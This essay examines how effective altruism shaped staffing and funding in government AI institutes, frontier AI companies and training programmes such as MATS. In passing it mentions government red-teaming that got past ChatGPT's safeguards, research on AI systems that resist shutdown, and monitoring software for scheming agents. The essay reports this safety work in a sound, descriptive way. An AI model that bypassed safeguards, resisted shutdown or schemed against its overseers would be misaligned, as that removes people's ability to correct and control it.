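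Ministers can also move the whole organisation. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that housed the institute, and responsibility for it passed to the Cabinet Office, according to the latter's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott, the founding director, would run a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government. The institute also faces demands from Parliament. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. A grant-funded nonprofit has to satisfy its donors, but a committee of legislators cannot demand its time.

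### Testing by consent

The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the 2025–2026 annual report of DSIT, its former department. It found major safety gaps in every leading model it examined. Davies's team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and, as usual, shared the results with the company so it could fix the problems. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and released its findings six days after Anthropic announced it.

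All of this depends on the companies' consent, because the institute has no legal power to make them share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access returned only after 17 days. That month, Burnham faced questions in Parliament after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

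Even willing companies hold information back. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers learn nothing about how companies train and build their top models, but the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be partly true if companies discuss their methods in general terms and withhold the details. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so a count of its papers would understate its work. Researchers who join from a university or an EA-funded nonprofit give up some freedom to publish but gain access to models and threat intelligence that outsiders rarely have.

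### Paul Christiano and the revolt at NIST

The best-known argument about EA inside a US government AI institute was over the expected appointment of Christiano. The Department of Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over the appointment. They reportedly feared that Christiano's association with EA and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. The report came two and a half years before the Trump administration's attacks on EA in September 2026.

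VentureBeat based its report on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", whom it did not name. One of them alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody knew until that day. The order reportedly came from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment but printed no reply from any of them.

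VentureBeat's report doesn't specify whether its two sources worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, so the sources might have spoken for a large group of scientists or only for themselves. VentureBeat had already written about a "widening web" of effective altruists in AI security, so it had an interest in the theme, though that doesn't make the report false. The story had gained no further support by April, when an Ars Technica article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, treated the opposition as rumour and cited the same two anonymous sources.

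Raimondo confirmed the appointment in April 2024, naming Christiano head of AI safety. The post was below Kelly's, so Slashdot's headline that he would run the institute was wrong. His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, focusing on abilities that matter to national security. At OpenAI he had led the language model alignment team and done pioneering work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He had also started a project for independent testing of advanced models, which became part of the nonprofit METR.

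His ties to EA, to which the scientists reportedly objected, are less clear. VentureBeat described him as known for them, but it quoted no statement by him and did not explain whether they involved membership, money or ideas.

VentureBeat also quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, who defended Christiano's appointment but understood the worry about it. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that President Biden's executive order on AI had assigned to NIST. Elsewhere he said that the order's tight deadlines made quick hiring necessary. But he said that NIST had traditionally made careful measurements of well-understood things, and he called testing general-purpose models for hypothetical risks "uncharted territory". He hoped that Raimondo would reconsider if NIST lost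 its best scientists over the appointment. A NIST scientist could share his unease about method without caring whether Christiano was an effective altruist.

Evidence of unease about process is firmer, because it comes from named legislators who put their complaint in writing. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST to criticise its lack of transparency. They objected that it had announced no competitive process for grants connected with the new institute, including a possible grant to RAND, a think tank with links to EA. The British regulator also had to relax its requirement for open competition to allow quick hiring.

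Christiano took up the post, but in February 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that the new administration's planned cuts could end the institute, because most of its staff were still on probation and so easy to dismiss. The institute survived, and in June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title. It is unclear what happened to Christiano's post after that. The Center's budget has hardly changed, and the $10 million for 2026 matches the upper limit that the Senate majority leader announced in March 2024. Its September 2025 agreement with the British institute covered measurement, standards and staff exchanges, the sort of work that NIST's scientists reportedly wanted protected.

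### Brussels and Tokyo

Unlike the British institute, the European Commission's AI Office has legal powers. It enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, and it can demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies that break the rules. The Commission planned for 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. McAleese's list gave the office only 50 full-time equivalents, probably because most of its work fell outside what he counted. Its first head, Lucilla Sioli, is a career Commission official with a doctorate in economics. The Commission normally requires EU citizenship for jobs at the office, which rules out many staff of American and British safety organisations. Only one unit, which deals with the most capable models, has "AI safety" as its title.

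Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also handles cybersecurity. Its first head, Akiko Murakami, had worked in research at IBM and then led digital work at the insurer Sompo Japan. Japan is one of ten countries that, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, have set up bodies like the British one, often with British help. Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the following year. If ideas from the EA-linked safety community reached these governments, many probably came through the British example, which officials could adopt without meeting anyone from the movement.

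### Whether the early advisers' priorities lasted

Christiano advised the British taskforce, and Leung, according to the Cabinet Office, played a leading role in establishing the institute. Their earlier work covered alignment, testing models for dangerous abilities, and the governance of advanced AI. All three remained part of the institute's work after it was renamed, the prime minister changed twice, and it moved to the Cabinet Office. Alignment also has a dedicated government grant programme. Control is another of the seven example research areas the institute lists, although the main machine learning conferences rarely cover it. In this respect the institute's agenda is closer to that of EA-linked organisations than to that of academic machine learning.

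The strongest sign of continuity came at the end of November 2026, when the AI Security Institute's two directors signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. According to *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on the German blog ai-monitor, Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as a result.

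The letter's signatories were de Zoete, who had worked for a Conservative minister and for the Brexit campaign, and Burnikell, who entered the civil service through an internship for students from poorer backgrounds. Their official biographies list no job at an EA organisation. In 2016 the fear that AI will escape human control was mostly limited to a few groups with EA connections, but ordinary senior officials now raise it in writing with a prime minister. Some of their evidence came from METR, a project that Christiano began and that still informs the British government, although he does not work for the government himself.

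This is good evidence that concern about AI safety has outgrown effective altruism, but much weaker evidence that the movement's advisers brought that concern into government. Bengio, who did not need EA to become worried, led the report that Kyle cited, and Sunak remembers hearing the warning from company chiefs. GCHQ would have wanted to know about AI-assisted hacking in any case. The early advisers more likely influenced the work on alignment and control, which an intelligence agency has less obvious reason to study. But Irving had worked on alignment at two AI companies and could have brought the subject with him. To separate these influences, a historian would need the 2023 papers in which the taskforce chose its first projects, with the names of the people who argued for each.

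## Staffing of safety teams at AI companies

AI companies disclose less about their safety staff than governments do. The public learns who works on these teams mainly from research papers, company announcements and, increasingly, resignation letters. Investors are easier to identify, so the companies' best-documented ties to effective altruism are financial. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began with quite different ties to the movement.

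### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's concern about dangerous AI is older than effective altruism. Shane Legg, who founded the company in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, already thought advanced AI might cause human extinction. He and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who later funded work on existential risk, also invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and has paid its safety researchers since, so their salaries do not depend on EA donors.

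Those researchers began publishing as a group around 2016. One of their early papers, written with Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, described how to build a learning system that does not resist being switched off. The current team's leaders have similar connections. Rohin Shah did his doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, and Allan Dafoe founded the governance centre where Jade Leung worked before she joined the British government. Anca Dragan, who heads the wider safety organisation, is a Berkeley professor known for research on how robots should interact with people. In August 2024 the team reported that it had grown by 39% the year before and by another 37% so far that year, nearly doubling in about twenty months.

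Shah and Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team, are both on an informal list that a commenter called calebp posted on the EA Forum in reply to Arden Koehler's *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025). He named thirteen people who he thought were doing valuable work on AGI and were "at the very least EA-adjacent". He acknowledged that some of them would reject the label and that his sample was biased because he knows many effective altruists. He was describing shared values, though everyone he named had also written on the EA Forum.

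### OpenAI

OpenAI received early funding from effective altruists. Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant in 2017, when Dario Amodei was leading safety work there, and Paul Christiano later ran the language model alignment team. Both had left by early 2021. Jan Leike, who came from DeepMind, took over alignment research, and in July 2023 he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, became joint heads of a new "superalignment" team. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that products had taken priority over safety, then joined Anthropic.

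By then the directors with ties to EA had also left OpenAI's board. Karnofsky, who had gained a seat through Open Philanthropy's grant, left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. Another director, Tasha McCauley, sat on the board of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. In November 2023 Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

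Two of the four directors who voted against Altman had public EA ties, but the board had six members, so those two could not have removed him without Sutskever and D'Angelo. A commenter called titotal, replying to Koehler, overstates EA's part by describing these events as "EA board members" trying to fire Altman for lying. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. The crisis is therefore poor evidence of how effective altruists use power in a company. The two directors with the clearest ties to the movement did lose their seats, and titotal adds that Altman has since publicly split with EA.

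OpenAI's later safety leaders came from more varied backgrounds. Aleksander Madry, the first head of its preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, was an MIT professor who had studied how to make models resist inputs designed to fool them. The company has also lost more safety staff. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

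Two informal sources suggest that, of the three companies, OpenAI now has the weakest links to the movement. None of the thirteen people calebp named worked there at the time. *How did the AI safety talent pipeline come to work so well*, a short history on the EA Forum, lists the Anthropic and DeepMind safety teams among the places that brought people into useful work from 2022 onwards, but does not mention OpenAI's. Both sources give examples rather than counts, so they are weak evidence.

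### Anthropic

Anthropic has the most public EA ties of the three. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Scribner reports that Time magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million, in 2022. Investors with links to EA or to existential risk work thus led the rounds that raised Anthropic's first $700 million or so. Their role later shrank, as Amazon alone agreed to invest up to $4 billion in 2023 and the administrators of the bankrupt FTX sold its stake in 2024. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for its grant to OpenAI, whereas an investor may simply expect a profit.

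EA ties also extended to Anthropic's governance. In 2023 the company named five trustees to a new body that would gain the power to appoint some of the company's directors. They included Christiano and the person then running the American charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. Christiano stepped down when he joined the US AI Safety Institute. The trustee Anthropic added in 2025, Richard Fontaine, runs a national security think tank.

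Several people have moved from EA-funded organisations to Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an Open Philanthropy grantee. Karnofsky joined in 2025. That November, Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was leaving the funder after almost seven years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. At Open Philanthropy he had led the team that examined the beliefs behind its choice of causes, including how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. The month before Carlsmith's announcement, William MacAskill, a leading effective altruist, had named AI character in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) as a neglected area that effective altruists should take up.

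In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026), who regards effective altruism as a dangerous cult, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and Dario Amodei one of the first effective altruists. Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, although people can take part in a movement's early discussions and still reject its name. The public record shows early investors, trustees and staff with EA ties, but not that the movement directs the company, as "EA organization" suggests. Anthropic also now has much larger commercial backers.

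No published figure gives the share of effective altruists among safety staff at Anthropic or the other two companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many followers of the movement took jobs at the three companies, often in safety, but gives no number.

### How ordinary hiring took over

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that Hubinger, his former manager, took up AI safety nearly ten years ago, well before companies could profit from language models. When such work paid little and impressed few people, anyone who chose it almost had to believe in it. Now that safety teams pay well, a job on one is much weaker evidence of a person's beliefs.

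Pay for safety staff is now very high. MacAskill has mentioned starting packages of around $1 million a year, including equity, which is about five times the highest salary that the UK's AI Security Institute offers below its senior leaders. Equity makes up much of the difference. At the end of 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares, and shares in a company whose value is rising quickly can be worth more than the salary. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Some employees with EA ties plan to give much of this money away, so high pay can also be an altruistic reason for them to take the job.

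Alignment has also gained status, going from a fringe subject to one that leads to jobs at some of the world's best-known companies. Koehler, who runs the website of the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, worries that hype, money and politics in the AI industry will pull people away from doing good. One person who read a draft of Koehler's memo remarked that it can get harder to judge how altruistic someone's motives are from their work on AI alone.

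The work has also widened. A company that sells a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people has to stop fraudsters and stalkers from using it, defend its systems against hackers, and test each new model before release. People who have done similar jobs at banks, social networks and security firms can do this work without having read Bostrom. Trust and safety teams, which write and enforce the rules on how customers may use a product, existed at internet companies long before large language models. Machine learning researchers can move into safety from neighbouring subjects, as Madry and Dragan did.

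David Robinson's career at OpenAI suggests how quickly its staff has changed. When he resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years, he described himself as one of the company's longest-serving employees, though OpenAI was almost eleven years old. If someone who joined in early 2023 was among the longest-serving, most of the staff arrived after ChatGPT had made AI a famous and well-paid industry. The few people who had come to OpenAI earlier through EA money and friendships would now be a small part of the company, even if all of them had stayed. This inference is about the whole company, and its safety staff may have changed more slowly.

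### The Elmore and West exchange

Koehler mainly argued that 80,000 Hours should keep teaching EA ideas and encouraging people to join the movement, because making AGI go well will need people who can think flexibly and in moral terms. Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, replied on 27 September 2025 that "EA AI Safety is a talent program for Anthropic". She wrote that 80,000 Hours had done a great deal to persuade people that the answer was a high-powered job working with AI companies. She said the EA she had loved was willing to do what was right even when it was "scrappy and unglamorous", but she thought young effective altruists were now afraid of not seeming elite and sophisticated.

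Ben West, who has worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism and at the testing nonprofit METR, replied on 3 October. He said he too was often annoyed that effective altruists preferred the status, pay and comfort of the leading companies to projects he thought more useful. But in his experience, they were also "very disproportionately" the people doing the unglamorous work. He estimated that effective altruists usually made up less than 25% of a leading company's trust and safety team, but more than 80% of the scrappiest AI safety projects he had worked on. He asked whether Elmore's experience was different.

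She did not dispute his figures. She replied on 12 October that training effective altruists in technical safety leads them to the companies, because so much of that work depends on being there. She said there was plenty of useful technical work elsewhere in theory, but in practice a job at a company was "the attractor". She also worried about what happens to a movement's culture when so many of its most talented people work for the companies.

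West and Elmore can both be right, because he estimated what share of each team are effective altruists, while she was concerned about what share of effective altruists go to the companies. Suppose that 300 effective altruists work on AI safety, with 200 at companies, on teams with 1,000 members in all, 60 on small projects with 70 members in all, and 40 elsewhere. Effective altruists would then make up 20% of the company teams and 86% of the small projects, in line with West's estimates, yet two thirds of them would work for the companies, as Elmore fears.

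West's figures have other weaknesses. They are impressions, and the second covers only projects he chose to join, most of which probably recruited through his own circle. "Less than 25%" could mean 20% or 2%. One would also expect to find the fewest effective altruists on a company's trust and safety teams, so we can infer little from his figure about alignment or interpretability teams, where the share may be much higher. David T, another commenter in the same discussion, suggested that small institutes devoted to preventing AI catastrophe check at interview whether applicants share their outlook, while people with a general interest in AI can earn more elsewhere without such a check. If so, the 80% share on small projects partly reflects who gets hired, and not only a greater willingness to do dull work.

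Despite these weaknesses, the estimates are useful as testimony from someone with direct experience. If the true share were anywhere near even the lower figure of 25%, EA would supply far more company staff than its small size would suggest. Individual cases such as Carlsmith's support Elmore's claim that EA supplies Anthropic with staff, but nobody has shown how many. An anonymous survey of the safety staff at a single company would be better evidence than recollections.

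### Departures and warnings in autumn 2026

In September and October 2026 several people left the companies or urged others to do so. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), though some reports took him for a member of the safety staff. His resignation therefore removed nobody from a safety team, but it does show that alarm about AI had spread to the people who build the models.

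Coxon's ties to EA are in dispute. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon was an effective altruist before he was an AI researcher. Goertzel, a long-standing AGI developer who rejects most predictions of doom, cites Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received EA grants. He also cites a $20,159 scholarship that, according to the Capital Research Center, Coxon received in 2022 from Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures.

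The fellowship is a very indirect tie to effective altruism, because an organisation can take EA money and admit people who have no interest in the movement. The scholarship would matter more, since the programme supported people who wanted to work on the long-term future. But Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip", and the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. Goertzel also suspects that Coxon timed his exit for maximum effect. By Goertzel's own account, though, Coxon left two months before his shares vested, and the money he gave up makes that motive less likely. As far as is known, Coxon has not called himself an effective altruist. He told Time that he hoped to do public communication like that of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of advanced AI.

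Hubinger replied to Coxon the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He stayed in his job. Hubinger has clearer links to effective altruism than Coxon does, through his earlier employer and his posts on the EA Forum. Benton had left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August, and published his reasons after Coxon's resignation. He wrote that many of his former colleagues were "terrified" of the systems they were building but believed that if they stopped, less careful people would take their place. He mentions no connection to EA, and his job at METR is no better evidence of his philosophy than his job at Anthropic was.

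David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He announced his resignation on 3 October in an essay in The Atlantic, which The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises. He wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants, and thought OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He objected that the company releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, which he said "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. He told NPR, in Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that the culture was broken. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson has no known tie to EA. His argument would be familiar to engineers in aviation or nuclear power, and it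 does not appeal to future generations or to the philosophy of doing the most good.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He granted that company staff have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought that company safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wrote that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years because he did not want to believe that his life's work could do harm, and that the release of ChatGPT changed his mind; he did not trace his concern to EA.

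Bengio is not known to have called himself an effective altruist, but two EA-linked donors, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, were among the first to fund LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. They and a few other donors gave about $30 million. According to Bengio, the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million in October 2026, far more than the EA-linked donors gave.

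These speakers are not a fair sample of company staff. Reporters notice employees who resign loudly, while those who stay and say nothing leave no record, so unhappy employees may look more typical than they are. The speakers' disagreement over whether to work at the companies does not follow EA lines. Elmore, who came out of the movement, and Bengio, who did not, both oppose working there. Hubinger and Carlsmith, who have EA ties, chose Anthropic. According to Goertzel, 80,000 Hours has for years advised people to join such companies and change them from within.

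## Records of training programmes and funders

AI companies seldom reveal how their safety staff entered the field, but the charities that train newcomers publish a good deal about themselves. Some list every donor, and a few report how they choose applicants and what past participants went on to do. These charities make up the field's talent pipeline, the courses, fellowships, groups and advisers through which people enter it. A typical newcomer joins a student group or takes an online course, spends a few months on a research fellowship and then applies for jobs.

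### University groups

Many people who now work on AI safety first encountered the subject in an effective altruism group. By 2023, students at several leading universities could join a separate AI safety group instead. One organiser, who had run Stanford's EA group before helping to set up MIT's AI safety group, reported that MIT's AI safety programme drew about five times as many applications as its EA programme, with similar publicity. The organiser said the gap was wider among applicants with strong technical backgrounds. The pattern was apparently similar at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, though these were impressions rather than published counts.

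The organiser wanted more effort to go into AI safety groups. Professors and graduate students will come to a group with technical content, and members pick up skills that help them get jobs. EA's reputation had also suffered just as AI risk was getting favourable attention, and, like Zabel, the organiser thought that newcomers did not need EA's moral philosophy to see the case for working on AI. But the organiser didn't expect EA ideas to disappear from these groups. Members still have to work out which projects would reduce risk most. Effective altruists also do much of the field-building (recruiting, training, funding and connecting people), so newcomers will meet them and some will adopt their outlook.

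An advocate of EA groups wanted both kinds of group to exist, arguing that some people who ask how to do the most good would never join a club about AI. The advocate added that a network of people who care about the broader question would still be useful if AI turned out to be dangerous in a different way from the one effective altruists expect. The MIT organiser conceded that many of the people likely to achieve most had joined EA first and switched to AI later. The advocate also thought that AI safety might go better if effective altruists were a large faction of the field but not an overwhelming majority, because members of a close community can trust one another too readily and take outsiders' ideas less seriously.

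The funding has since split along the same line. Open Philanthropy passed its support for EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism, then closed its university programme and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building organisation founded in mid-2024. Kairos kept roughly Open Philanthropy's standard for choosing student organisers, and in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* it told EA groups to apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism instead. It had three staff in January 2026 and has since raised $50 million (Kairos, 2026). It also runs SPAR, which it calls the largest research training programme in the field, and workshops for people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity.

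### Courses and careers advice

Outside universities, many people start with a course from BlueDot Impact. The organisation began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, and 400 people took its first AI safety course in 2022. BlueDot Impact reports training 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and its figure for 2026 is more than 10,000. It has raised $71 million from donors including Coefficient Giving, and has moved its headquarters to San Francisco.

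Courses on this scale reach people with no history in effective altruism. A research manager at MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, spent seven years analysing data for the Seattle Mariners baseball team. MATS says he changed career in 2025 after taking courses from BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, another training programme. One of his colleagues came by an older route, having started effective altruism and AI safety groups in two Californian cities.

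80,000 Hours, the EA careers organisation, decided in 2025 to concentrate on helping AGI go well. Its guides and job board now also serve people who want to work on AI but know little about the rest of EA. Coefficient Giving refers newcomers to these resources. MATS recommends the 80,000 Hours career guide, podcast and job board to its applicants, along with a separate EA Opportunities Board. An applicant who acts on these recommendations forms a tie to EA, perhaps without noticing.

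### How MATS grew and chooses its fellows

MATS is the best-documented step between the courses and a job. Students at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran its first trial in late 2021 under the name ML Alignment Theory Scholars. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, was the only mentor. The organisers asked mentors on the Cambridge course that grew into BlueDot's to suggest promising people. They paid each recruit for ten hours a week over six weeks to explain and extend an earlier piece of alignment research.

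MATS's money came from Open Philanthropy, the main EA funder, which recommended three early grants worth $195,000 in total. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) dates its first grant, of $250,000, to 2019, when the future MATS was a student side project. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent staff.

MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is an independent charity with a few dozen staff. In 2025 it advertised on the EA Forum that it had helped more than 450 researchers in three and a half years, and that over 200 of them worked at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute. McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the whole field that year, so MATS may have trained a sizeable part of it.

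According to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* (2026), the programme received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and chose among them in three stages. Applicants first described their background and picked research areas, and a language model removed those who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest on research skill, technical ability and soft skills, and about 600 went forward. Those applicants then applied to particular mentors, who drew up ranked lists. At least one mentor listed 189 people, and 126 (5.7% of all applicants) received offers.

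One part of the application comes close to measuring shared values. MATS asked applicants to rank a set of AI risks and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that the organisation cares whether applicants work on AI safety "for the right reasons". Mentors put 15.1% of the top fifth of scorers on their lists, compared with 3.8% of the bottom fifth. However, the correlation between score and success was only 0.14, so the score accounts for about 2% of the variation. The score also does not identify effective altruists, because someone who has never heard of the movement could agree with the reference order.

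Other parts of the process favour people the field already knows. A reference from an AI safety organisation helped more than any other type of reference. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors listed 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants, though the returning applicants may simply have improved.

MATS's analyses of selection, earlier experience and alumni careers do not report ties to EA. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes the size, education and student status of the applicant pool. The application form asked which courses and research programmes people had done, which would have shown how many came through EA-linked ones. But a fault in the form swapped the two follow-up questions, so the answers are unreliable for everyone who had not ticked both boxes.

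### What the alumni surveys can show

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 responded. In explaining how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from a mentor and 13 individual support from staff. Skill was the most common single answer, although MATS's summary ranks it below connections and credentials. Résumé, connections and references together make up 75 of the 126 mentions. If connections and credentials matter this much, the people who choose MATS's mentors and write its admission rules have considerable influence over who enters the field.

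The survey is a poor guide to where alumni work. MATS treats the results as an upper limit, because successful alumni are more likely to reply. Some of the figures are also hard to believe. Of 18 respondents from the most recent cohort in the survey, 94% are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company. Members of a company's safety team might count in both groups, but it is unlikely that nearly all the respondents are on such a team.

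Surveys like this cannot show whether the alumni would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people it had rejected. BlueDot, for example, advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role. The closest evidence she found was from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases of employers hiring someone it had suggested whom they had not otherwise been considering.

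Thomas-Walters pointed to an older survey, from 2024, in which 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen would probably have found another way into alignment research. In the same survey, which 46% of alumni from the first four programmes answered, 78% thought their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure looks stronger than it is because it combines "possibly" with "probably".

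She suggested following up applicants who narrowly missed a place, since they probably differ little from those who barely got in. MATS's own data support this, because everything in an application explains at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. In the discussion that followed, MATS's chief executive, Ryan Kidd, said the programme's main aim was to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, not to recruit only those who would otherwise have stayed out. He added that Coefficient Giving had never published its several detailed studies of MATS's impact. If most fellows would have joined the field anyway, EA money made it grow sooner, but much of that growth would have happened without it.

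### Ties without the name

MATS does not describe itself as part of effective altruism, but its donor list makes the connection obvious. MATS's *Financial Transparency* shows about $20.9 million in cash gifts for 2025. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $20.0 million of that, or 96%. In 2024 Coefficient Giving gave about two thirds of the $6.2 million total. Most of the rest came from the charity that had managed MATS's finances before MATS became independent, which may have been passing on older grants. AI companies gave only computing credits, such as $100,000 worth from Google in 2025 and $120,000 worth from OpenAI in 2026.

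The people overlap as well. According to his EA Forum profile, Kidd organised the EA group at the University of Queensland from 2018 to 2021, while doing a doctorate in physics. He now sits on the boards of two other AI safety organisations and advises several more. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, disclosed in his letter that his wife joined MATS in December 2025 as a research manager. She was also an experienced recruit from industry, having spent the previous ten years as a data scientist at Uber.

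A newcomer can therefore go from a student AI safety group to a BlueDot course, then to MATS, then to a job at Google DeepMind, without attending an EA meeting. The same donor helps to pay for every step except the job. This person would have a strong tie to EA through funding but would not describe themselves as part of it.

The claim that AI safety has outgrown effective altruism is thus much stronger for how people in the field identify than for who funds them. If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped giving, MATS would lose nearly all its cash income, but DeepMind's safety team, which Google pays, would keep its budget. The field no longer depends on EA donors where companies and governments pay the salaries, but the charities that train many of the applicants for those jobs still do.

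### Grants from governments and companies

Few routes into the field clearly began outside the movement. The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, probably comes closest. It has made its first 60 awards, and its total funding has reached £27 million (about $36 million). Its partners include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic. It funds research and does not teach beginners, so applicants must have learned the subject elsewhere, perhaps at BlueDot or MATS. It is also only partly independent of EA networks, since Kidd advises another partner, Halcyon Futures.

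The large AI companies fund outside research through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million. One grant went to Apollo Research for software that monitors AI agents for signs of scheming. Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, says Apollo would not exist without MATS, so in this case the companies were paying for expertise that EA money had helped create.

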